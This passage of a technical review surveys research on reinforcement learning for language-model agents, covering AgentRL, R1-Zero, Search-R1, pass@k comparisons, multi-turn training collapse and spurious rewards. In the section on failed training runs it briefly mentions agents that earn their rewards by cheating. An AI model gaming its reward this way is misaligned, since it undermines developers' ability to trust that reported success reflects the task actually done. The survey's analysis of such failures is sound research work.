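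Many turns also make each attempt slow, because the agent has to wait for searches, commands and tests. If one attempt takes five turns and another takes a hundred, the processor running the shorter one sits idle until the longer one ends. To avoid this, *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses some processors to produce attempts continuously while others update the model. The attempts then become stale, because the model has changed by the time it learns from them. AgentRL limits the queue of finished attempts and empties it at each update, so that none waits long.

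Slightly outdated copies of a model can help it keep exploring during training. As RL makes successful actions more likely, the model tries fewer alternatives. AgentRL counters this by keeping some older copies and choosing at random which version takes each step. Without this mixing, a 14-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 65.0% to 60.7%.

### Reinforcement learning applied to a base model

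Developers usually apply RL to a model that has already had SFT, which makes it hard to tell what RL could do alone. DeepSeek avoided this problem by applying RL directly to a base model to produce R1-Zero.

In a short prompt, the researchers told the model to reason before answering, but didn't suggest how to reason. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. An intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and reconsidered. The researchers hadn't trained it on demonstrations of this habit, though its pretraining text probably contained some.

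R1-Zero also started from a capable model. Before RL, its accuracy on the AIME competition was 15.6%. At that rate, if all the questions were equally hard, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would include at least one correct answer. The training questions were different, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that groups with no correct answers were not a serious obstacle.

The reward did not encourage readable reasoning, and R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

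R1-Zero reasoned without tools, so it wasn't an agent. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a model that could search Wikipedia. This is the closest test of whether RL alone can turn a base model into an agent, though the agent is simple and takes at most four actions per question.

The prompt included instructions for marking a search query and an answer. When the model wrote a query, the scaffold added three passages from Wikipedia to the text. If it wrote neither a query nor an answer, the scaffold added a sentence saying that the action was wrong and that it should think again. The model received a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one.

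One question was where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. A model trained by RL without a search tool guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found that the singer was Britney Spears, searched for her birthplace and answered "McComb, Mississippi". It also ran an unnecessary third search.

Trained with PPO from the 7-billion-parameter base model, the Search-R1 agent averaged 43.1% accuracy across seven question sets. The best alternative without RL, which searched once for the original question and put the results in the prompt, averaged 30.4%. On HotpotQA, the agent scored 43.3%, compared with 27.4% for the far larger PaLM with ReAct prompting, although the two used different search tools and Search-R1 had trained on other HotpotQA questions.

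In the learning curves for a base model, responses became much shorter during the first hundred steps as the model dropped unnecessary words, and the reward rose slightly. After that, the model searched more often and the reward rose quickly. It could probably earn rewards before it had learned to search well, because a model can answer some of these questions from memory. A software agent can't begin this way, because it can't repair a project without using the tools.

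Jin and colleagues masked the retrieved passages during training, as developers do with the environment's replies in SFT. Without this masking, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

They compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models:

| Model size | Algorithm | Base start | Instruction-tuned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | PPO | 30.3% | 32.5% |
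| 3 billion | GRPO | 31.2% | 33.6% |
| 7 billion | PPO | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 35.0% | 39.6% |
| 14 billion | PPO | 47.9% | 43.3% |

Jin and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models started with higher rewards and learned faster than the base models, but both ended training with similar rewards. Neither kind scores consistently higher in the table, and at 7 billion parameters, which one scores higher depends on the algorithm. Models learned faster with GRPO than with PPO, but GRPO training sometimes collapsed at a late stage, which may explain some of these differences. *ReSearch* (2025) also used GRPO to train models to search, without demonstrations of reasoning.

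For this kind of agent, instruction tuning saves time but isn't essential. Search-R1 also shows that RL can be enough to turn a base model into a simple agent, but not that RL is necessary, since Su and colleagues built a web-research agent from a base model by imitation. Search-R1 also doesn't test RL on a model whose training data is known to be free of chatbot text, because the Qwen2.5 base models date from 2024, when such text was already common on the web.

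### AgentRL and the chat models it started from

AgentRL covers a wider range of tasks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on five kinds of task at once: household chores in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop, database queries, questions about a large store of linked facts, and Linux commands. The Qwen models had no SFT warm-up and made eight attempts at each task.

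The 32-billion-parameter model succeeded 37.2% of the time on average with prompting alone and 70.4% after RL. The best prompted model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning, succeeded 58.2% of the time, and GPT-5 succeeded 52.2% of the time. Even the 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.0% after RL. These comparisons favour AgentRL because its models had trained on the same kinds of task. On an unfamiliar test of tool use, the 32-billion-parameter model gained only 1.5 points, and 14-billion-parameter models trained on a single kind of task did poorly on the others.

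Zhang, Liu and colleagues also recorded how often the 14-billion-parameter model submitted an answer at all, whether right or wrong:

| Task | Success before RL | Success after RL | Submitted before RL | Submitted after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 8.7% | 91.5% | 7.0% | 92.6% |
| Shopping | 17.6% | 58.5% | 72.5% | 98.0% |
| Databases | 48.4% | 72.2% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Linked facts | 35.3% | 72.8% | 74.7% | 94.7% |
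| Linux | 26.0% | 43.6% | 54.8% | 84.7% |

The two measures seem to come from separate runs, which would explain why the success rate slightly exceeds the submission rate for household chores. Even so, RL seems to have taught different things in different tasks. In the Linux tasks, the success rate among submitted answers rose only from about 47% to 51%, so most of the improvement came from finishing more often. In shopping, that rate rose from about 24% to 60%, so the agent must also have chosen better products.

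In the household tasks, the untrained model often failed to use the tool for taking actions. In one example, while looking for a saltshaker, it repeatedly made invalid moves and returned to the cabinets. The trained model quickly found the saltshaker on a countertop. PaLM had completed 71% of ALFWorld games in 2022 with worked examples in its prompt, so much of RL's improvement here may have come from learning an unfamiliar interface rather than learning to plan.

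The reward function penalized attempts that ran out of turns or grew too long, scoring them −0.2, while a wrong answer scored 0. If four of eight attempts run out of turns and the other four give wrong answers, GRPO's formula assigns the first four an advantage of −1 and the others +1. The model can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt fails, but it learns only to finish within the limits.

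The Qwen models that AgentRL started from were finished chat models that could already follow instructions and, in most cases, call tools, although AgentRL calls them "base models". The 7-billion-parameter model needed a worked example in its prompt to produce valid tool calls in ALFWorld. GLM-4-9B, the one model from another family, had to learn the tool-call format from a small set of demonstrations before RL could begin. It then reached an average of 65.0%.

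## What reinforcement learning adds in controlled comparisons

AgentRL's models succeeded far more often after RL, partly because they had learned to submit an answer before running out of turns. Such a gain could mean that a model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only that it more reliably solves problems it already solved occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, a developer with a good verifier could get much of the same benefit by running the original model many times and keeping an attempt that passes.

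Several groups have tried to separate these effects by testing a model on the same problems before and after RL. On mathematics without tools, RL seems mostly to improve reliability. On tasks that take many turns, there is some evidence that it does more than that.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

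$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With *k* = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, it shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%. But if a problem counts as solved when any of 14 attempts succeeds, the base model is slightly ahead, at 51% to 50%. With 100 attempts, the base model's average score rises to about 99%, while the RL-trained model's stays at 50%.

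Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They tested base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions that other groups had trained by RL with verifiable rewards, on six sets of mathematics problems. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. Another RL-trained model was nearly 30 points ahead of its base model on a single attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

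Yue and colleagues also found that pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell during RL training even as single-attempt accuracy rose. The base models assigned reasonable probabilities to the RL-trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could have produced them without RL. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods mostly make a model favour good solutions it could already produce, whereas distillation from a stronger model often let a student solve problems that its base model couldn't. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

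Some of RL's advantage on a single attempt may come from teaching the model what an answer should look like, rather than from improving its mathematics. The base models received no worked examples in their prompts, and they often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses.

### Lucky answers

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and with enough attempts it probably will. For example, every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

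Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL outperformed its base model at every tested *k*, up to 1,024.

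They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, that faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and that a share *p* of the model's attempts reason correctly. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages under GRPO are

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{faulty}}=\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

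where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and *p* is 0.2, then 42% of attempts reach the right answer. The average advantage is about +0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for faulty reasoning. A lucky answer still earns a positive advantage, but faulty reasoning produces fewer right answers overall, so training tends to make it less common.

This argument is sound if α is greater than β, but it doesn't show that RL produces new reasoning. The share of correct reasoning could rise from 1% to 90% without the model using any new methods. Wen and colleagues' measurements are more direct evidence in the dispute, although they rely on a fairly small model to judge difficult mathematics.

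Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers. They took the hardest problems that the base model could solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and read every solution that ended in the right answer. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25. Among the hardest AIME problems, the base model solved six whose reasoning they could classify, and it had a sound solution for five of them. These samples are small, especially for AIME.

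Programming is a better test because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of test cases by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the base models overtook the RL-trained ones in programming too. But Wen and colleagues cite another group whose RL-trained model kept its lead on newer programming problems. Luck probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' success at large *k*.

Whoever is right, RL is still useful to someone who wants one good answer, because a user with an open problem has no answer key for picking out the one correct attempt in a thousand.

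### Adding a search tool

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might teach more if the model interacted with an environment over many turns. Some tasks require that interaction. An agent that doesn't know who directed a film has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person to find their nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, repeating the attempt won't help much.

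Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured pass@(k,T), which is pass@k when each attempt may use at most *T* rounds of interaction. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeed within the limit, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}(k,T)=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts in which every attempt failed.

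In one controlled comparison, researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model, on the same 200 questions from HotpotQA. The SFT version learned from one demonstration per question. The RL version made eight attempts at each question and received a reward when its answer matched the correct one. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts it needed.

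The tests included 100 two-step questions like the one about the director, 100 questions that required two independent searches, and 100 mathematics problems with no tool. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, with up to five rounds of searching where it had the tool. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once:

| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
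| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two-step searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the two-step questions, the starting model scored slightly higher than the RL model on a single attempt (36.3% versus 33.5%). The two were about equal at four attempts, and the RL model scored four points higher at 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do, while SFT on the same questions reduced it.

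### How much the counts show

The expansion rests on very few questions. After RL, the model solved five two-step questions that the starting model hadn't, and failed one that the starting model had solved. A simple calculation, which isn't Zhai and colleagues' own, shows how easily this could happen by chance. If RL had made no difference, each of the six changes would have been equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one would be

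$$\frac{2\times(1+6)}{2^6}\approx 0.22$$

That is weak evidence. The comparison between RL and SFT provides stronger evidence. Of the ten two-step questions that only one of these two models solved, the RL model solved nine. The same calculation gives 2 × (1 + 10)/2¹⁰, or about 0.02. But Zhai and colleagues made several comparisons, and this was the most striking. They also compared only one main training run of each kind, so the calculation can't show whether a second run would give the same result.

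The mathematics scores suggest that the counts are noisy. The SFT model solved five more mathematics problems than the starting model, although its training contained no mathematics, and this change is larger than RL's net gain of four on the two-step questions. A checkpoint of the RL model from 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 two-step questions, only one more than the starting model.

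A model that answers a question correctly in 1% of attempts would still fail 64 times in a row about half the time, so 64 failures do not show that the question is beyond it. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so in principle it would eventually write any answer given unlimited attempts. Whether RL has expanded a model's abilities therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed.

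The demonstrations also put SFT at a disadvantage. Zhai and colleagues built them from the dataset's annotations, so the demonstrator always searched for the exact title of the right page, even when nothing it had read revealed that title. The SFT model had to guess what the demonstrator knew, the same kind of hidden information that causes trouble in Ortega and colleagues' examples. SFT also made the model's searches less varied. In 64 attempts at a two-step question, the SFT model tried about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model. Demonstrations from a capable agent that had to find the pages itself might have worked much better.

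On the five questions that only the RL model solved, the starting model's first search usually found the paragraph with the right name. It then repeated the original question, picked the wrong name, or wrote a query so specific that it missed the next page. The RL model tended to copy the name directly into its second search.

Zhai and colleagues describe this as a shift in probability among strategies that the starting model already had, which is close to Yue and colleagues' account of mathematics. But when a task's steps depend on earlier ones, a slight improvement in what the model does between two searches may let it occasionally solve a problem that the starting model failed in all 64 attempts.

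### Recovering from mistakes

Longer tasks provide firmer evidence that RL can keep its lead over many attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on four kinds of task: crossing a grid of ice in the game FrozenLake, writing programs with feedback from tests, calling software tools, and querying a database. After RL with GRPO, the models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts rose to 128. The same held with two other RL algorithms.

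But the lead depended on how many turns the agent had. These are the smaller model's scores when it had eight attempts at each task, first with a quarter of the normal turn limit and then with all of it:

| Task | Start, short limit | RL, short limit | Start, full limit | RL, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
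| Software tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With the short limit, RL did not improve the score on any task and lowered it on programming. Some FrozenLake maps can't be crossed in so few moves, but that can't explain the programming result. Each turn in the programming task is a complete submission, so an agent could in principle solve every problem in one turn.

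The researchers trained these RL models only with the full turn limit. When they varied the limit during training and told the model how many turns it had left, the programming score rose to 38.1% with the short limit and 61.2% with the full one. Developers can therefore avoid much of this weakness by changing how they train the model.

To find out why extra turns mattered, the researchers compared single actions. They collected equal numbers of situations from each model's attempts and had each model propose 16 next actions in every situation. In programming, they scored an action by the share of tests the submitted program passed. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming the agent would play perfectly afterwards.

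The RL model's actions were better on average than the starting model's in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations, and their overall average quality was slightly lower. RL had improved the outcome of whole attempts without generally improving the next action.

The result changed when the researchers made the agent take a bad move in FrozenLake or had a weaker model spoil the program. The RL model then chose the better action in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of FrozenLake situations. It also recovered more often than the starting model. From the same spoiled programs, it succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. In FrozenLake, it succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6%.

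This is what one would hope for from a method that trains a model on its own mistakes. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained by SFT, so it doesn't show that RL teaches recovery better than demonstrations that contain mistakes and corrections.

The finding about single steps also depends on how the researchers scored them. A programmer with ten submissions might sensibly use an early one to learn which tests fail. That draft would score badly as a single action even if it helped the programmer succeed. The FrozenLake values have a different problem, because they assume perfect play and the agent makes mistakes. If it often slips on narrow paths, a longer but safer route may be the better choice. In the three-card game, too, the best opening depended on how well the player would play later. RL trains the model to choose actions that work given its own later behaviour, so the model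 may be right to choose moves that a perfect player would avoid.

### Plausible actions, improbable trajectories

An agent can also improve at a whole task through many small changes. Suppose success requires 20 particular actions in a row. If the starting model takes each one with probability 0.5, it completes the sequence about once in a million attempts. If RL raises each probability to 0.8, the agent completes it about once in 87 attempts. Before RL, each action was already quite likely, but the full sequence was too rare to find by repeated sampling.

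The researchers behind *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* looked for this effect in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They started with how surprising the RL model's actions were to the starting model. If an action *a* consists of tokens *w*₁ to *w_m* and follows a history *h*, its surprisal is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_{\text{start}}(w_j\mid h,w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})$$

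Surprisal, which is lower for more probable actions, averaged 12.20 for the RL model's actions and 10.25 for the starting model's own. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so the starting model could plausibly have taken many of the RL model's actions.

They then compared whole attempts. For each turn *i*, they took everything the model wrote, *r_i*, including its reasoning, and added up

$$\sum_{i}\left[\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(r_i\mid h_i)-\log\pi_{\text{start}}(r_i\mid h_i)\right]$$

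The total is positive when the RL model is more likely than the starting model to write the whole attempt. It was about 228 for the RL model's successful attempts and 26 for the starting model's. Longer texts tend to produce larger totals, so the researchers also compared pairs of attempts of similar length, and a difference of about 186 remained.

Because these are natural logarithms, a total of 228 means that the RL model was *e*²²⁸ times as likely to write the attempt. This ratio compares the probabilities of the exact words, and an agent can carry out the same plan in different words, so it doesn't show that the starting model could never have succeeded in the same way. A small change in phrasing habits, repeated over thousands of tokens, would also produce a large total. The analysis is consistent with RL making long sequences of good actions much more likely, but it can't show how much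 of the difference comes from better plans and how much from wording.

### Reaching a good position and finishing from it

An agent's early actions affect how hard the rest of the task is. If one agent has already found the object it needs and another is still opening cupboards, comparing their next actions won't show which agent makes better decisions. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) addressed this by having one agent start a task and another finish it.

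The researchers used pairs of models that other groups had released, one trained with SFT and the other with RL. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the first agent had up to 48 actions. If it reached a position exactly two correct actions from success, the program copied the game and gave one copy to each model. Each model saw the full history and had only two actions to finish.

Liu and Qian call the share of attempts that get to such a position *reach*, and the share of those positions from which a model completes the task *solve*. In unfamiliar rooms, the SFT model got to such a position in 13.3% of 120 attempts, and the RL model did so in 82.5%. Both models then started from identical copies of the resulting 115 positions. The SFT model completed the task from 56.5% of them and the RL model from 95.7%. The RL model succeeded from 45 positions where the SFT model failed,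 and the reverse never happened.

In one of those 45, the agent was holding a pencil that belonged on a shelf. The SFT model wrote that it should go straight to the nearest shelf, but it used its next action to look around the room. It then walked to the shelf and ran out of actions. The RL model walked to the shelf and put the pencil on it. The SFT model's failure is another example of the gap between knowing and doing that Schmied and colleagues found in bandit tasks.

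The RL agent's advantage before that point was even larger. Of the 104 attempts in which the SFT agent never got within two actions of success, 102 ended in loops of repeated actions. Extra time didn't help the SFT agent much. In a separate test in familiar rooms, the RL agent reached a finishable position within 8 actions 47.5% of the time, while the SFT agent, given 48 actions, did so 15.8% of the time.

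Liu and Qian also tested all four combinations of starter and finisher on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent collects travel information and then writes an itinerary. There, the second model took over just before the first agent's final output. These are the success rates for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Starts the task | Finishes the task | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | TravelPlanner |
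|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 5.8% | 20.0% |
| SFT | RL | 12.5% | 29.4% |
| RL | SFT | 48.3% | 38.9% |
| RL | RL | 79.2% | 58.9% |

In ALFWorld, having the RL model finish the task added 6.7 points when the SFT agent had started it and 30.8 points when the RL agent had. The difference between those gains was 24.2 points (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 35.0). The simplest explanation is that a good finisher can't help much if the first agent rarely gets close to completing the task. The corresponding difference for TravelPlanner was 10.6 points, but its interval ran from 0.6 to 20.6, so the true difference could be very small.

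These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that RL doesn't improve single steps. All of Liu and Qian's ALFWorld positions are close to the end of the task, and the earlier experiments also found that RL's advantage grew later in an attempt. The baselines differ too, since one comparison uses the model that RL started from and the other uses a model trained by SFT.

That SFT model was also unusually weak. In 2022, PaLM completed most unfamiliar ALFWorld games with prompting alone, while this agent rarely got within two actions of success. The set-ups differ, but the gap is too large to treat the SFT model as a fair example of what imitation can do. Liu and Qian also did not control how much data or computation went into each model. Their experiment shows where one RL-trained agent improved on its SFT counterpart, but it does not show how much RL would add to a model that already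 imitates well.

### Practice after imitation on real robots

In robotics, RL can be compared with stronger models trained by imitation, because companies have collected large numbers of human demonstrations. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described Recap, a method that uses RL to improve a robot model after imitation training. The robot attempted tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and people sometimes took control to correct it. A second model estimated which actions had brought the robot closer to success, and training made the robot favour those actions.

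Physical Intelligence reported that this more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Practice can evidently add a lot even after extensive imitation. However, the human corrections resemble the expert's advice in DAgger, so they probably account for some of the improvement. Completions per hour also depend on speed, so a robot could double them by folding the same shirts in half the time, without learning to fold anything new.

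### What the starting models had already learned

The language-model experiments use fairly small models. The largest in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion parameters, and the agents in the other comparisons had between 1.5 and 8 billion. A small model may make more basic mistakes that RL can correct, such as looping or misusing a tool. But a larger model may occasionally succeed at much harder tasks, which would give RL more to build on. The experiments don't show which effect would matter more in frontier models.

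The agent experiments also don't compare RL with no RL. Zhai and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct their base model, but Alibaba has said it used RL to train Qwen2.5's chat models. Alibaba trained the small Qwen3 chat models mainly by distillation from larger models that had been through RL. The names Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B normally refer to those chat models, so the experiments on recovery very probably started from models distilled this way. Liu and Qian's agents also come from the Qwen family.

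This earlier training could bias the results in either direction. It may already have taught the starting models some of what RL would teach them, which would make the gain from RL look smaller. Or it may have given them the habits of checking and retrying that made the later RL work so well. Yue and colleagues avoided most of this problem in mathematics by using true base models, but those models had no tools and no environment to act in.

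## Where reinforcement learning fails to give the intended agent

The RL-trained models in those comparisons came from successful training runs, but many runs fail. Some collapse partway through, and others produce an agent that can do only the tasks it trained on or that earns its rewards by cheating. These failures are relevant to whether RL is needed because the usual fix for several of them is more supervised training.

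### Collapse over many turns

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen chat models on four tasks. The simplest was a bandit with two arms, Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15. Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average even though Phoenix gives more on most pulls. The other tasks were WebShop; FrozenLake, where slippery ice often sends the agent sideways; and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target and can't pull it back.

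In the bandit and Sokoban, scores rose at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the bandit model offered various guesses about what the names Dragon and Phoenix implied. By step 150 it wrote nearly the same sentence about choosing Dragon every time, without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. RL strengthens whatever wording happened to come with a reward, so that wording appears in more attempts and is rewarded again. As the attempts become alike, their rewards do too, which leaves little to compare. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If eight attempts succeed and one takes an extra move, that trivial difference produces advantages as large as those between success and failure.

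There were some warning signs before the collapse. In FrozenLake with PPO, the spread of rewards within groups fell sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not fall until about step 90. At that point the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each parameter change, spiked, and recovery became unlikely.

The most effective fix was to train only on the starting positions where the model's attempts earned the most varied rewards. Keeping the top 75% of these positions delayed the FrozenLake collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. GRPO runs benefited less than PPO runs. Dropping the penalty for drifting from the original model and letting probabilities rise a little further before clipping also helped.

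But a stable run can still produce a poor agent. A model with half a billion parameters, trained with RL, solved about 21% of the puzzles in each of Sokoban and FrozenLake. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 solutions from an exact search program, which used no RL, and it scored 74.6% on Sokoban and 23% on FrozenLake. The two models' test puzzles may have differed somewhat, but the Sokoban gap is too large for that to matter much. Copying probably helped less in FrozenLake because the ice moves the agent at random, which limits the use of a planned route.

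The reward also failed to preserve the model's reasoning. Over 200 steps of Sokoban training, the written reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90, and a version trained without reasoning scored about the same. Sometimes the model described a position that didn't match the board and still earned a high reward.

In a sequel, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a failure that is harder to notice. Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a model's text is, and take high entropy as a sign that the model is still exploring. But entropy has two parts:

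$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

*X* is the situation the agent faces and *Z* is its reasoning. The conditional entropy *H*(*Z*|*X*) measures how much the reasoning varies when the agent faces the same situation repeatedly, and the mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) measures how much the reasoning depends on the situation. *H*(*Z*|*X*) can stay high while *I*(*X*;*Z*) falls to zero, in which case the model writes varied boilerplate that would suit any puzzle equally well.

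The researchers tested for this by checking which of the batch's prompts made a given piece of reasoning most probable. With 64 prompts, pure boilerplate reasoning would be matched to the right prompt only 1.6% of the time. A related measure correlated with final performance at 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. The researchers trace the problem to prompts whose attempts all earn similar rewards. For these prompts, the reward has almost no effect on the update, but the drift penalty and the entropy bonus keep their full strength and push the reasoning for every prompt in the same way. Dropping such prompts helped here too.

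### Broken formats and rounding errors

Reinforcement learning (RL) can also make an agent lose the ability to call its tools. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations that required several tools, and its performance suddenly fell to nearly zero. RL had made the special tokens that open a tool call and end a message far too likely. These tokens first appeared in the middle of ordinary replies. Eventually the model produced almost nothing but one token followed by the other.

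The model still did fairly well when the test used a different format, so it hadn't lost the ability to use tools. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on other tool-use data before reinforcement learning (RL) prevented the collapse. A newer Qwen model still collapsed occasionally after SFT, though it reached a much higher score first. Alternating between SFT and RL made training steadier but hurt performance on unfamiliar formats and content.

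Some collapses come from the training software rather than the task. Developers usually generate attempts with one program and calculate the updates with another, and tiny numerical differences make the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token. GRPO's ratio of these probabilities then differs from 1 even before the model has changed. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary training with a version that removes these differences, and finds that the mismatch alone can trigger a collapse.

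Researchers haven't settled on a remedy. *ARLArena* (2026) reports that tolerant clipping leads to collapse, whereas training improves steadily when clipping is applied to the probability of a whole sequence rather than to each token. *T²PO* (2026) attributes collapse to long stretches of reasoning that add noise but little information. *RTPO* (August 2026) still describes multi-turn training as unstable and notes that models that improve on short tasks often get worse as the number of turns grows.

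### Habits the model must already have

Even when training is stable, reinforcement learning may improve one model far more than another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started similarly bad at the game. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

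Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results, abandoned approaches that weren't working, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target much more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only if it appears in some successful attempts, so there was less to strengthen in Llama.

Gandhi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on worked puzzles that showed the habits before starting RL. After RL, Llama did as well as Qwen, even when every worked solution was wrong, as long as the solutions showed the same habits. Llama stayed at 30–35% after fine-tuning on reasoning filled with meaningless placeholder tokens, so longer answers alone didn't help. In another experiment, further pretraining on mathematical text selected for these habits also let Llama match Qwen.

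Gandhi and colleagues conclude that such habits are necessary for this kind of improvement. That is a bit strong, since Llama did improve without them, and Countdown is a game of trial and error in which backtracking is unusually valuable. But the wrong solutions are good evidence that the fine-tuning taught the model a way of working rather than the answers. RL then trained the model to work that way when it helped. When the model had learned all four habits, RL kept the checking and backtracking and largely dropped the other two.

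### Rewards that carry no information

With some starting models, a useless reward can appear to work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only what earned the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
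| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the model must have had most of this ability already. By contrast, OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, made significant gains only when rewarded for correct answers, and spurious rewards generally left Llama models no better or made them worse.

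Shao and colleagues link the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write its reasoning as Python code, even though it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without.

In the revised paper, Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping can strengthen such a habit even when the rewards are random. Suppose a token has a 90% probability and clipping starts at a 20% relative change. Clipping stops a decrease at 72% but never stops an increase, because a 20% rise would take the probability past 100%. Random updates in both directions therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely.

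The shift towards code can't be the whole explanation, though. If the model's accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of code to 90% would have given

$$0.9\times 60.9\%+0.1\times 28.0\%\approx 57.6\%$$

which is a gain of about 8 points, not 21.

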